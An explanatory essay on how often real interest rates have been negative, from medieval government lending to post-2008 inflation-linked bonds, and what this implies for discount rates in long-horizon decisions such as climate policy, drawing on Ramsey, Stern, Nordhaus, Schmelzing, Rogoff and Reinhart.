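# Negative and very low real interest rates in history, and what they imply for discounting the distant future

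## Real interest rates and the present value of a distant benefit

A real interest rate is an interest rate minus inflation, so it measures how fast a lender's purchasing power grows or shrinks. Economists use real rates to calculate what a future cost or benefit is worth today, which is called discounting. The choice of rate matters little over a few years, but over a century it can determine whether a project appears worthwhile. Historically, real rates have often been very low and sometimes negative, which makes it hard to choose a single market rate for discounting the distant future.

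### One loan and two rates of inflation

Suppose someone lends $1,000 for a year at 5%. That 5% is the nominal interest rate, the rate in money, so the lender gets $1,050 at the end of the year whatever happens to prices. On the day of the loan, flour costs $10 a sack, so $1,000 would buy 100 sacks.

If all prices rise by 2% over the year, a sack costs $10.20 at repayment and the $1,050 buys about 102.9 sacks. The lender's purchasing power has grown by 2.9%, which is the real interest rate. If prices rise by 8% instead, a sack costs $10.80 and the $1,050 buys 97.2 sacks, so the lender can buy nearly 3% less than at the start despite having $50 more.

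The usual shortcut is to subtract inflation from the nominal rate, which gives 3% in the good year and -3% in the bad one. This approximation has only a small error at ordinary rates of inflation.

A lender knows the nominal rate on the day of the loan but can only guess at future inflation. Economists therefore distinguish the ex ante real rate, which is based on the inflation lenders expected, from the ex post real rate, which is based on the inflation that occurred. If a lender charged 5% expecting 2% inflation, and inflation turned out to be 8%, the ex ante real rate was about 3% and the ex post real rate was about -3%.

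### What a million dollars in a century is worth today

The present value of a future payment is the amount that must be lent today to produce that payment when it is due. In the example in *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), £103 due in a year is worth £100 today at a rate of 3%, because £100 lent today becomes £103 in a year.

The general tool is the discount factor, written D(t): the value today of one unit of consumption at a date t years ahead. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, defines it as a threshold, the most consumption it is worth giving up now to get one extra unit then. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the discount factor falls as the date moves further away. With a constant rate r and continuous compounding (the investment earns interest at every instant, not once a year), the discount factor is

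$$D(t) = e^{-rt}$$

If the rate varies, the exponent is the sum of the yearly rates until the benefit arrives. The table applies the constant-rate formula to $1 million of purchasing power.

| Discount rate | Value today if due in 100 years | Share of face value | Value today if due in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2,479 | 0.25% | $6 |
| 4% | $18,316 | 1.8% | $335 |
| 2% | $135,335 | 13.5% | $18,316 |
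| 1.4% | $246,597 | 25% | $60,810 |
| 0% | $1,000,000 | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| -0.5% | $1,648,721 | 165% | $2,718,282 |

At a horizon of 100 years, lowering the rate by two percentage points multiplies the present value by about 7.4, and lowering it from 6% to 1.4% multiplies it by about 100. The last row applies the same arithmetic to a negative rate. If the best available investment loses half a percent of its purchasing power each year, someone who wants $1 million in today's money a century from now has to put aside $1.65 million now.

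### The alternative use of the money

The argument for discounting a distant benefit rests on what else the money could do. Suppose a sea wall costs $100,000 today and would prevent $1 million of flood damage in 100 years. If a safe investment earns 4% a year above inflation, $18,316 invested today would grow enough to pay for all the damage. That leaves more than $80,000 to spend now, so the wall is the worse choice. At 2%, the fund would need $135,335, so the wall is cheaper. The break-even rate is 2.3%.

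*Uncertain growth and the value of the future* (Masoliver, Montero and colleagues, 2018) treats the real interest rate as the measure of the trade-off between consumption this year and next, without examining what determines it. The paper is by J. Doyne Farmer, who studies complex systems at Oxford, the Yale economist John Geanakoplos and three physicists in Barcelona.

The argument holds only if somebody sets up the fund, leaves it alone for a century and pays it out to the people whose houses flood. The damage must also be of a kind that money can make good, and the return must last for the whole hundred years, which no market guarantees. *Discounting the Distant Future* (Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 2014), a companion paper by the same five researchers, points out that there is little market data for horizons much beyond 30 years.

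Greaves reports a second, political argument for market rates. Interest rates on credit markets reflect how much consumption people will give up now to have more later, and on this view a democratic government should weigh the future as its public does. The obvious weakness is that the people who would benefit a century from now take no part in today's credit markets.

### The Ramsey formula

The other way to arrive at a discount rate starts from ethics and expected growth. Its standard tool is the Ramsey formula, which goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey:

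$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

- r is the discount rate on goods, the same quantity as in the table.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference: how much less a given amount of well-being counts for each year it lies in the future, for no other reason than its date.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer. If η is 1, someone with twice the income gets half as much good from an extra dollar. If η is 2, a quarter as much.
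- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

To see where the formula comes from, compare one unit of consumption given up now with one unit gained at time t. By then people are richer, and at a steady growth rate the extra unit does them only a fraction of the good it would do today. Pure time preference shrinks that fraction further. Multiplying the two effects gives the discount factor:

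$$D(t) = e^{-\eta g t} \times e^{-\delta t} = e^{-(\delta + \eta g)t}$$

If consumption grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will be 7.4 times as rich as we are. With η at 1 and δ at zero, an extra dollar does them 13.5% as much good as it does us, the figure in the 2% row of the table. If consumption instead shrank by 1% a year, with η at 1 and δ at 0.1%, the formula would give a discount rate of -0.9%. The ethical approach can therefore produce a negative rate, as a bond market can.

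The formula combines two kinds of discounting that people often confuse. Discounting goods means that an extra sack of flour in a hundred years counts for less, mainly because the people who get it will have plenty of flour. Discounting well-being means that the same headache in the same sort of person counts for less because it happens later. Someone can refuse to discount well-being at all (δ = 0) and still discount goods at 2% or 4%. A real interest rate is always a rate on goods, so a negative rate doesn't imply that future people matter more than present ones.

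Greaves sets out both sides of the old dispute over whether δ should be zero. The main argument for zero is impartiality, since the date of a headache seems to have nothing to do with how bad it is. For another argument, suppose a person could live in this century or the next and would be slightly better off in the next, with everyone else unaffected. The later life seems better, yet a positive δ can rank it as worse. The economist Kenneth Arrow favored a positive δ because he calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, a zero δ would require people to save over two thirds of their income for their successors. Others reply that this result is a reason to raise η instead, since a higher η gives less weight to gains for people who will be richer anyway.

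Experts haven't settled on a value for δ, the rate of pure time preference. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discounting (*Discounting disentangled*, 2018). The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. Even at 1.1%, well-being a century away counts for only a third as much as well-being today.

The market approach and the Ramsey formula can give different rates for the same project. Greaves argues that this is less of a contradiction than it looks, because they are used to answer different questions. Suppose the Ramsey formula gives 2% and capital earns 4%. The sea wall, which in effect returns 2.3%, is then a better use of $100,000 than consumption now, but a worse one than an investment that earns 4%.

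### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate policy. The *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, prepared by a team under the economist Nicholas Stern and published by the British government in 2006, put the cost of inaction at 5% or more of world output each year, "now and forever", and called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist whose DICE model is among the standard tools of the field, had for years found that it was efficient to start with modest cuts and make sharper ones later. Greaves traces the disagreement almost entirely to the discount rate.

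Stern's rate was 1.4%, from a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1 times growth of 1.3%. The 0.1% stood for the chance that humanity dies out, the only reason the review accepted for discounting well-being. Read literally, it means a chance of nearly one in ten per century. Sources differ on Nordhaus's rate. Masoliver and colleagues cite 4%, and at times 6%; Drupp and colleagues give 4.5%; Greaves gives 5%, from a δ of 1% and an η of 2 times growth of 2%. Some of the spread probably arises because the rate in DICE changes over time, so any single number is a simplification, but all these figures are far above Stern's. Preventing a million dollars of damage a century from now justifies spending about $247,000 today at Stern's rate, $18,000 at 4% and $2,500 at 6%.

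The gap matters so much because the damage comes late. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, reports that in one of the review's more pessimistic scenarios, average losses are below 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200.

Nordhaus tested the role of discounting by running DICE three times. With the model's usual settings, the best carbon price for 2005 was $17.12 per ton of carbon. With Stern's δ of 0.1% and nothing else changed, it rose to $159. The third run kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25, so that the model again matched observed returns on capital, and the price fell back to $19.55. The high carbon price therefore came from a low discount rate on goods, which treating future well-being as almost equal to our own does not by itself imply. Accordingly, Nordhaus (2007) objects to the near-zero δ in combination with Stern's particular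 utility function, and to the mismatch with real interest rates and savings rates in the market.

Nordhaus also imagined that scientists found a flaw in the climate system that would cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onward. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying about 15% of a year's world consumption today to remove it. This is because a loss proportional to output grows along with output, which cancels the growth part of Stern's rate and leaves only the 0.1%. At the review's growth rate, consumption per person rises from $7,600 to about $94,000 by 2200, and severe climate damage would reduce that to $81,000. Nordhaus doubted that poorer people today should make large sacrifices to spare much richer people such a loss.

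These are serious objections to a δ of 0.1% with an η of 1, but they give much weaker support to a discount rate of 4% or 5%. The case for that rate depends on the market rate, which changes. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, cut the average discount rate in DICE for 2020 to 2100 from 4.2% to 3.9% because market interest rates had fallen. Their rate now starts at 4.5% and drops to 3.4% by 2100. They made the change mostly by lowering δ from 1.5% to 1%, so they set the "ethical" parameter largely to make the formula fit the market.

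Most specialists now take a position between the two camps. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, the median recommended risk-free rate was 2%. More than three quarters of respondents found 2% acceptable, and 92% found some rate between 1% and 3% acceptable.

Farmer, Geanakoplos and their co-authors take their evidence from markets, as Nordhaus does, and end up close to Stern. They estimate that real interest rates averaged nearly 3% in nine countries with fairly stable histories. They don't apply that average to every future year, because real rates have often been negative and because averaging over uncertain future rates gives the low ones extra weight. Their rate for the distant future is about 2% for those nine countries and below zero for five others. $1 million due in 200 years is worth about $2,500 today at 3% and over $18,000 at 2%. If real rates have often been low or negative,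 which rate suits the distant future, and is the historical average the right figure to take from the record?

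## How often real interest rates have been negative

Governments have often repaid lenders with less purchasing power than they borrowed. The measured frequency ranges from about 7% of years for the safest government borrowers since the 14th century to 56% of the time for Chile since 1925. It depends on the borrower, the years covered and how researchers matched interest to inflation.

### Fourteen countries

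Masoliver and colleagues made the broadest count by country, collecting interest rates and consumer prices for 14 countries. Their series cover between 87 and 318 years, and all but Argentina's run to 2012. On average, real rates were below zero 26% of the time.

Their real rate is what someone earned, after inflation, by buying a ten-year government bond and holding it to maturity. For each year, they subtracted average inflation over the following ten years from the bond's yield. In 1972, for example, ten-year US Treasury bonds yielded about 6.2%, or 6.0% with continuous compounding. Consumer prices then rose by about 8.4% a year until 1982, so the real rate for 1972 was about -2.4%. This is an ex post rate, calculated from the inflation that actually occurred, which few lenders in 1972 expected.

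| Country | Data | Share of time negative | Years negative | Average real rate in those years | Average real rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 1925–2012 | 56% | 43 | -25.1% | -6.8% |
| South Africa | 1920–2012 | 43% | 36 | -0.6% | 1.8% |
| Japan | 1921–2012 | 33% | 26 | -16.1% | -2.2% |
| Italy | 1861–2012 | 28% | 40 | -13.3% | -0.3% |
| Sweden | 1868–2012 | 28% | 38 | -1.9% | 2.3% |
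| Spain | 1821–2012 | 25% | 45 | -3.0% | 5.7% |
| Australia | 1861–2012 | 23% | 33 | -2.7% | 2.6% |
| Canada | 1913–2012 | 22% | 20 | -1.2% | 2.9% |
| Argentina | 1864–1960 | 20% | 17 | -8.8% | 2.4% |
| United States | 1820–2012 | 19% | 37 | -1.8% | 2.6% |
| Denmark | 1821–2012 | 18% | 33 | -1.7% | 3.2% |
| Netherlands | 1813–2012 | 17% | 33 | -1.9% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 1820–2012 | 14% | 25 | -100% | -10.7% |
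| United Kingdom | 1694–2012 | 14% | 45 | -0.1% | 3.3% |

The 26% is a plain average over countries, so Chile's short record counts as much as Britain's long one. Dividing the total number of years with negative rates by the total number of years on record, across all countries, gives about 23%.

Countries where real rates were often negative did not always have very negative rates. South Africa had negative rates three times as often as Germany, but they were only slightly below zero on average. At the average negative rate in the table, a lender who put $1,000 into a ten-year bond would have got back $942 of purchasing power in South Africa, $835 in the United States and $264 in Italy. In Germany the lender would have got back about five cents, because the hyperinflation of the early 1920s dominates the average.

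The British depth of -0.1% looks like a mistake. Prices in Britain rose by nearly 13% a year between 1970 and 1980, and the Bank of England's discount rate at the end of 1970 was 7%. That puts the real rate for that one year at about -6%, while 45 years at -0.1% add up to only -4.5%.

Perelló, Montero and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical analysis and stochastic interest rate modelling for valuing the future*, repeat the same counts and describe the raw data in more detail. They used discount rates for Britain and Chile because they had no government bond yields for those countries. Spain has no records from the summer of 1936 to the end of 1940, a period that includes the civil war. For Japan, they filled a gap between 1946 and 1948 by repeating the last yield before it. These gaps and substitutions would not change the overall results much.

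The ten-year averaging has a larger effect. A single burst of inflation lowers the real rate on every bond outstanding at the time, so it can produce up to ten negative years in a row. Britain's 45 negative years may therefore come from a handful of inflations. The averaging also removes the last ten years of each series, because a ten-year bond bought in 2005, for example, had not matured by 2012. Judging by the number of records, the British and American real rates stop at about 2002, and Argentina's stop at about 1950, before its worst inflation. The 26% figure therefore leaves out the period of low rates after 2008.

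### Why Britain's share rises from 14% to 38%

In their later study of Britain and the United States, Farmer and colleagues report that ten-year real rates were negative 38% and 30% of the time, respectively. The earlier figures were 14% and 19%. The two studies share most of their authors and average inflation over ten years in the same way, so the difference needs an explanation.

The most likely explanation is that the shares cover different years. The later study again lists ten-year rates for Britain back to 1694, but 38% of those 309 years would be 117 negative years, compared with 45 in the earlier count. The later study also uses three-month Treasury bills, whose records start only in 1900 in Britain and 1920 in the United States. If the new shares cover only the years with both kinds of data, 38% of about 103 years gives 39 negative years in Britain, and 30% of about 83 years gives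 25 in the United States. Both numbers fit within the earlier totals of 45 and 37.

Farmer and colleagues don't state which years the shares cover, so this is an inference. It is consistent with another passage in their paper, where they say the data span roughly 100 years for Britain and 80 for the United States.

If the inference is right, Britain had about six negative years in the two centuries before 1900 and about 39 in the century after. The United States had about 12 in the century before 1920 and 25 in the eight decades that followed. The most plausible reason is that money stopped being tied to gold or silver. Until 1914 Britain mostly kept the pound tied to them, and prices that rose in wartime tended to fall back afterward, so inflation seldom lasted long enough to outweigh ten years of interest. Since no major country has gone back to gold, the 20th-century share seems a better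 guide to the future than the 14%.

The three-month rates are a useful check because they don't depend on a ten-year average. Farmer and colleagues subtracted only the same year's inflation from these rates, and the real rate was below zero 32% of the time in both countries. So in the 20th century, real rates on both short and long loans were negative about a third of the time.

### Seven centuries of lending to governments

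Paul Schmelzing, an economic historian, extended the record back to the early 14th century in *Eight centuries of global real interest rates, R-G, and the 'suprasecular' decline* (2020). He combined archival and printed sources on long-term lending in economies that together made up 78% of advanced-economy output. Negative long-term real rates affected around 20% of that output over the whole period, according to a passage that Capital Spectator quotes from the paper. The share rose by 0.012 percentage points a year, or about eight points over seven centuries.

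Quartz's *What interest rates dating back to 1311 tell us about today’s global economy* gives the average share for several periods:

- 18.6% from 1313 to 1750
- 20.8% from 1880 to 2018
- 0% from 1984 to 2001
- 25.9% from 2009 to 2018

The figures varied widely around these averages. In *Eight Centuries of Interest Rates*, Koning reads one of Schmelzing's charts as showing that economies with 47% of advanced-economy output were borrowing at negative real rates in 1589. The longest stretch on record without a negative real rate was the 17 years before 2001, so anyone who formed an idea of normal interest rates in the 1980s and 1990s did so in a very unusual period.

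Schmelzing's *The 'suprasecular' stagnation* reports that the global average real interest rate, weighted by output, was negative in 158 years between 1314 and 2018, or 22% of them. A second series follows only the safest government borrower of each age, none of which ever defaulted on principal. It was negative in 52 years, or about 7%.

Real interest rates were negative more often after 1900 in both series. At least 40 of the 158 negative years came after 1900, so rates were negative in about a third of the years since then, compared with a fifth of the years before. For the safest borrower, the share rose from about 5% to about 18%.

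Early negative real rates had a different cause from recent ones. Medieval governments usually paid around 10% above inflation, but a failed harvest or an epidemic could raise prices so fast that the real rate fell below zero for a while. The standard deviation of the global real rate, taken over 30-year windows, once reached 6.7 percentage points but has averaged 1.75 points since 1980. Real rates now go negative because the average is low enough for a small shock to push them below zero. This matters more for discounting over a century, because a low average reduces the return in every year, while one bad harvest has little effect on the total if returns are otherwise 10%.

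These figures are less precise than they look. Schmelzing (2020) warns in *Global real rates, 1311–2018*, a summary for the Bank of England's staff blog, that the early data involve interpolation (drawing a line between known values to fill gaps) and suit decades better than single years. Any count of negative years in the 1300s is therefore rough. The data also cover only Britain and Italy at the beginning, according to Koning, with the United States included from 1786 and Japan from 1881.

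### When rates fall below zero

Negative real rates tend to come in runs, usually when prices rise faster than lenders expected or when a government keeps its borrowing costs down. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022) find in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022* that global real rates plunged during the Black Death of 1348 to 1351. In Schmelzing's data, German rates dropped steeply between 1619 and 1621, when German states debased their coins at the start of the Thirty Years' War.

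In the 20th century, the main periods of negative real interest rates were during the world wars and the inflation of the 1970s. Farmer and colleagues find that the real rate on three-month US bills fell below -10% during the Second World War. In Britain, the real rate fell close to or below -10% in four separate periods. US real rates stayed negative after the war because the Federal Reserve held long-term Treasury yields at or below 2.5% until 1951, while prices jumped as wartime controls ended.

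Real interest rates can average below zero for more than 20 years. The three-month real rate averaged only 0.9% in Britain and 0.8% in the United States over the full record. When Farmer and colleagues divided each record into four equal blocks of more than 20 years, the lowest block average was -0.4% in Britain and -1.2% in the United States. Someone who rolled over Treasury bills for two decades could therefore end up with less purchasing power than they started with.

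The ten-year figures place the same events earlier. They use inflation over the life of the bond, so the inflation of the 1970s already lowers the real rates for the late 1960s. A chart of ten-year rates can therefore make real rates appear to fall before the inflation that caused the fall.

Real rates have gone negative in two more periods since 2008. After the financial crisis, they went negative despite low inflation because nominal yields in many countries fell close to zero or below it. In 2021 and 2022 the cause was inflation again. In March 2022 US consumer prices were 8.5% higher than a year before, while one-year Treasury bills paid less than 2%, so the real rate measured with past inflation was around -7%.

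### A falling trend

The negative episodes took place while real rates in general were falling. Schmelzing puts the decline since the late Middle Ages at 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points a century, depending on the type of loan. Rogoff and colleagues estimate 1.7 points a century for long-term government debt in eight countries. The table below gives their averages by period, with growth rates for the same countries. The last column is output growth minus population growth.

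| Period | Average real rate | Output growth | Population growth | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1318–1500 | 11.17% | 0.14% | -0.17% | 0.31% |
| 1500–1800 | 5.87% | 0.48% | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| 1800–1914 | 3.67% | 2.08% | 1.03% | 1.05% |
| 1914–2021 | 1.14% | 2.99% | 0.81% | 2.18% |

This is hard to reconcile with the Ramsey formula, in which faster growth per person means a higher discount rate. With η at 1, the rise in growth from 0.3% to 2.2% should have raised the rate by about two percentage points, but the rate fell by ten. Rogoff and colleagues find a correlation of -0.45 between slow movements in real rates and in output growth. The 90% interval runs from -0.85 to 0.10, so even seven centuries of data don't establish that the relationship is negative. But the table makes it hard to believe that growth was the main influence on interest rates over this period.

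Rates may have fallen partly because lending to governments became safer. Rogoff and colleagues suggest that governments became less likely to default and that their bonds became easier to sell, though they leave a proper test to others. Schmelzing's data on private German mortgages support this idea. These loans were secured by land and buildings, could be transferred by lenders, and were exempt from usury laws. Until about 1650 their rates were well below those on public debt, and they have fallen by only 0.6 percentage points a century. If these mortgages were closer to riskless loans than public debt was, most of the fall in government rates came from lower risk. Schmelzing accepts that risk and liquidity were important but argues that they can't explain the whole decline.

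The real interest rate averaged 6.16% over seven centuries, but much of that probably compensated lenders for the risk that a king would not repay. For discounting flood damage in 2126, the average would therefore be a poor estimate of the safe return on a fund meant to pay for that damage.

There are also reasons to doubt that the trend will continue. NBER's *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, a digest of the same research, notes that the decline doesn't appear in data for the last 150 years alone. Schmelzing identifies two long reversals, from about 1320 to 1480 and from about 1520 to 1650, when real rates on public debt stayed high relative to the trend. These cover about 290 of the 700 years. The estimated pace of the decline also depends on the starting point. Schmelzing gets a fall of 2.8 percentage points a century when starting from the 1379 peak of 18%.

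Still, a slow decline in rates has a large effect over a century. The passage in Capital Spectator gives a 2018 trend value of 1.56% for the safest long-term real rate. At a constant 1.56%, $1 million due in 100 years is worth $210,000 today. If the rate instead keeps falling by 1.6 points a century, it reaches zero after about 98 years, and the same million is worth $468,000. Quartz reports that Schmelzing's extrapolations put long-term real rates below zero much sooner, in 2038, so the date depends heavily on the series and the line fitted to it. Rogoff and colleagues think the decline will more likely level off at some lower bound, positive or negative, but they see no sign of that yet.

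### How fast rates return to the trend

A separate dispute is whether real rates tend to recover after a shock. If they follow a random walk, each change is permanent on average and they have no normal level to return to. If they are stationary around a trend, a rate that has dropped far below that trend will tend to come back. Most earlier statistical studies couldn't rule out the random walk.

Rogoff and colleagues argue that those studies had too little data. They assembled 16,479 nominal interest rates on government loans and left out 339 loans that rulers had forced on their lenders. They then tested whether the real rate tends to fall when it is above its trend and rise when it is below. They rejected the random walk for the global average and for each of the eight countries. Shorter studies could miss this because, in simulations, the test detected a return to trend only 63% of the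 time with 50 years of data, but almost always with 700 years.

They measure persistence by the half-life, the time it takes for half of a departure from the trend to disappear. For the global rate, the half-life was between about 1.4 and 2.5 years in each period before 1914. It rose to almost seven years between 1914 and 1980, when the long runs of negative rates occurred. After 1980 it fell to about 1.9 years.

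Part of this speed may come from how they measure expected inflation. They take a weighted average of inflation over the previous seven years, with a weight of 33% on the latest year and about 30% less on each earlier year than on the year after it. The effect of a single jump in prices on their real rate therefore halves in about two years, even if nothing else happens, which is close to the half-life they report for most periods. They also estimate half-lives period by period around a trend line, which could hide slow swings like Schmelzing's two reversals. The evidence is fairly strong that rates return to a trend, but weaker that they do so within two years.

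They also looked for structural breaks, dates at which the average level changed permanently. A method that searches for breaks without being given candidate dates found none in the global rate or in the Dutch, German, American and Japanese rates. It found one in Italy, two in Spain, three in France and four in Britain, the last of them in 1922. Another test, which checks dates that historians consider important, supports breaks at the Black Death and at the defaults of 1557. It also gives some support to breaks in 1914 and 1981, so the 20th century may not be quite as continuous with the past as the first method suggests.

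These results can't be compared directly with the fourteen-country table, because Rogoff and colleagues smoothed out the worst inflations. They drew a straight line through consumer prices in Germany from 1916 to 1923, in Spain from 1937 to 1939, in Italy from 1943 to 1945 and in Japan from 1944 to 1947. Masoliver and colleagues kept such years in, and the most negative rates in their table come from those years. Which treatment is better depends on whether lenders actually earned the measured rates in a hyperinflation, a question discussed in the next section.

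### Since 2008

After the financial crisis, the global real rate fell by 3.5 percentage points within a few years, according to a VoxEU column by the same researchers. Many economists concluded that real rates had fallen permanently. Rogoff and colleagues expected at least part of the fall to reverse, because every earlier period of unusually low rates had ended. But they acknowledged that rates were still clearly below the trend in 2022, well over a decade after the crisis. With a half-life of two years, most of the gap should have closed by then. They said they could not rule out a lasting change.

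Their later work extends the argument to short-term loans. In *Rethinking Short-Term Real Interest Rates and Term Spreads Using Very Long-Run Data*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) only urged caution about the idea of a break, because there was little data from after the pandemic. In conference slides from July 2025, Rogoff and colleagues find no structural break, even in 2008, in American short rates from 1831 to 2025 or British ones from 1801 to 2025. The half-life of a shock in the United States is 0.8 years since 1831 and 2.1 years since 1915. For forecasts two years or more ahead, models in which rates return to a normal level or trend did better than a random walk. They conclude that the shocks of 2008 and 2020 were temporary.

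In the paper's October 2025 version, Rogoff and colleagues conclude more firmly that their evidence goes against the consensus that the neutral rate has been permanently lower since the crisis. The neutral rate is the short-term real rate at which an economy runs at normal capacity with steady inflation. Nobody can observe it directly, which is one reason the dispute has lasted so long.

Inflation-linked bonds provide a more direct measure of real rates in recent years. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so the buyer knows the real yield at purchase. The yield on ten-year US inflation-linked bonds was negative from late 2011 to mid-2013, and again from spring 2020 to spring 2022. It reached a low of about -1.2% in August 2021. British yields fell to about -3% late that year, although British bonds are linked to a price index that usually rises faster than the standard measure of consumer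 prices.

Then the American yield rose to about 2.5% in October 2023, its highest level in well over a decade, and through 2025 it mostly stayed between 1.5% and 2.5%. Rogoff and colleagues would expect this rise if the fall after 2008 was temporary, though a few years of higher yields can't show whether it was. The swing also shows the risk of basing a discount rate for the distant future on one day's market yield. A payment of $1 million due in a century would have been worth $3.3 million at the yield of August 2021 but $82,000 at the yield of October 2023.

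## How inflation and hyperinflation distort measured real rates

Researchers calculate historical real interest rates from old records of nominal rates and prices. The result depends on which inflation rate they subtract, how many years they average over and which formula they use. These choices shift the result by a few percentage points at ordinary rates of inflation, but can shift it by thousands of percentage points in a hyperinflation, which economists commonly define as prices rising by more than 50% a month.

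### Which inflation to subtract

Few records show what inflation past lenders expected, so most long studies calculate ex post real rates. Farmer and colleagues do this and call it a "crude application of Fisher's equation", after the economist Irving Fisher, who held that nominal rates adjust to expected inflation. The method works well when lenders forecast inflation accurately, but otherwise the measured rate combines the real return they expected with the error in their forecast.

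The measured real rate also depends on the number of years over which it is averaged. Suppose Treasury bills pay 4% in each of two years, while prices rise by 6% in the first year and not at all in the second. The real rate is about -2% in the first year and 4% in the second, so it is negative in half the years. Over both years it averages about 1% a year, and someone who held bills throughout gained purchasing power.

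Price data are least reliable in the periods that produce negative rates. *Inflation (1913–1920)*, from German History in Documents and Images, shows that German wholesale prices doubled between 1914 and 1918 while the cost of living tripled. For a bond paying 5%, the real rate was about -12% a year using wholesale prices and about -20% using the cost of living. Germany had price controls and rationing, so even the cost-of-living index may understate how fast money was losing its value.

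Price controls can also shift measured inflation into the wrong year. While they last, official prices stay low and goods run short, so the measured real rate is too high. When they end, prices catch up quickly and the measured rate is too low. Carmen Reinhart and Belen Sbrancia warn of this problem in *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (2011), their study of government debt after the Second World War. They put the real rate on US government debt at -13.6% in 1946, but some of that year's inflation probably belongs to the war years.

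### Subtraction, ratios and logarithms

Researchers use three formulas to combine a nominal rate i with an inflation rate π:

- Simple subtraction: $i - \pi$
- The exact ratio: $\frac{1+i}{1+\pi} - 1$
- The log difference: $\ln(1+i) - \ln(1+\pi)$

The exact ratio gives the yearly change in the lender's purchasing power, which can't fall below -100% because the lender can't lose more than all of it. The log difference expresses the same change as a continuously compounded rate, which has no floor. Simple subtraction also has no floor, and it approximates both measures poorly when inflation is high. The table applies all three to a one-year loan at 5%.

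| Inflation | Simple subtraction | Exact ratio | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 8% | -3% | -2.8% | -2.8% |
| 100% | -95% | -47.5% | -64% |
| 1,000% | -995% | -90.5% | -235% |
| 1,000,000% | -999,995% | -99.99% | -916% |

Reinhart and Sbrancia use the exact ratio because inflation in some of the countries they study was too high for simple subtraction. Farmer and colleagues use logs, which are convenient over long horizons because you can add up yearly log rates to get the discount factor.

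The disadvantage of logs is that they give enormous weight to differences between near-total losses. A lender who keeps 1% of their purchasing power after a year has a log rate of -461%, while one who keeps a millionth has a log rate of -1,382%. Both have lost almost everything, but the second lowers an average three times as much.

### When a negative rate shows what lenders accepted

The two arguments for using market rates, described in the first section, call for different measures. One argument is that the money for a sea wall could be invested elsewhere. The relevant measure for that argument is the return the investment actually earned, regardless of what anyone expected. A fund that loses half its purchasing power to unexpected inflation still can't pay for the flood damage.

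The other argument is that a government should weigh the future as its public does. Only rates that people knowingly accepted are evidence of how they weigh it. Someone who lent at 5% expecting 2% inflation did not choose a negative real return, even if 8% inflation then produced one.

Inflation surprises should roughly cancel out over a long record if lenders err in both directions, but lenders can err the same way for years. According to Reinhart and Sbrancia, many people expected low inflation after the Second World War because most countries had experienced it after the First. Average inflation in the decade after 1945 was seven percentage points higher than in the decade after the First World War.

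Lenders can also expect a loss and have no good way to avoid it. This can happen under financial repression, which is regulation that holds interest on government debt below what lenders would demand if they were free to choose. Governments capped interest rates, stopped people from moving money abroad and required banks and pension funds to hold government bonds. The United States banned private holdings of gold coins and bullion from 1933 until the end of 1974, and its Regulation Q capped the interest that banks could pay on savings accounts.

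In 1951, the US Treasury offered to exchange its 2.5% bonds for bonds that paid 2.75% but could not be resold. William McChesney Martin, then an assistant secretary of the Treasury, told Federal Reserve officials that some people would think it was "a trick issue", and agreed that it was.

### Twelve governments after 1945

To study how governments reduced their large war debts, Reinhart and Sbrancia reconstructed the debts of twelve governments, security by security. They weighted the interest rate on each security by its share of the government's debt and adjusted the average for that year's inflation. The result is the real rate the government was paying on its whole debt, including old bonds, so it can differ from the rate available to a new lender.

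| Country | Period | Share of years negative | Average real rate | Lowest real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1945–1980 | 94% | -21.5% | -73.5% (1976) |
| United Kingdom | 1945–1980 | 67% | -1.7% | -11.2% (1975) |
| France | 1945–1980 | 65% | -6.6% | -34.5% (1948) |
| Ireland | 1960–1983 | 58% | -0.5% | -8.4% (1981) |
| Italy | 1945–1980 | 56% | -4.6% | -56.8% (1945) |
| Sweden | 1945–1980 | 56% | -0.4% | -7.9% (1952) |
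| Japan | 1945–1980 | 50% | -2.7% | -65.6% (1946) |
| India | 1949–1980 | 50% | -0.9% | -17.9% (1974) |
| United States | 1945–1980 | 50% | -0.3% | -13.6% (1946) |
| Australia | 1945–1980 | 44% | -1.2% | -14.1% (1952) |
| South Africa | 1945–1980 | 39% | -0.4% | -5.3% (1976) |
| Belgium | 1945–1974 | 28% | 0.5% | -7.4% (1974) |

On average, these rates were negative 55% of the time. The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares for Britain (58%) and the United States (47%) than its table does. The French figures leave out 1945 and 1946 because inflation was so high, and several other years because data are missing.

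Real Treasury bill rates followed a similar pattern. In a wider group of advanced economies, Reinhart and Sbrancia found that these rates were zero or below in 47% of observations from 1945 to 1980, compared with 10.5% from 1981 to 2009.

Comparing the ex post real rate with two ex ante rates, the one lenders expected and the one they would have asked for in a free market, separates the effect of surprise inflation from that of financial repression. Suppose lenders in a free market would charge 6%, but regulation holds the nominal rate at 3%. Lenders expect inflation of 4%, and prices rise by 7%. In a free market, lenders would have asked for a real return of 1.9%. Regulation lowers their expected real return to -1.0%, and the unexpected inflation lowers their actual return to -3.7%. Someone who later has only the nominal rate and the price index will calculate -3.7%, although lenders in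 a free market would have asked for 1.9%.

Nobody can observe the free-market rate for those decades, because most countries had similar controls. Reinhart and Sbrancia therefore assume real rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. On those assumptions, repression and inflation together saved the twelve governments about 1% to 5% of output a year.

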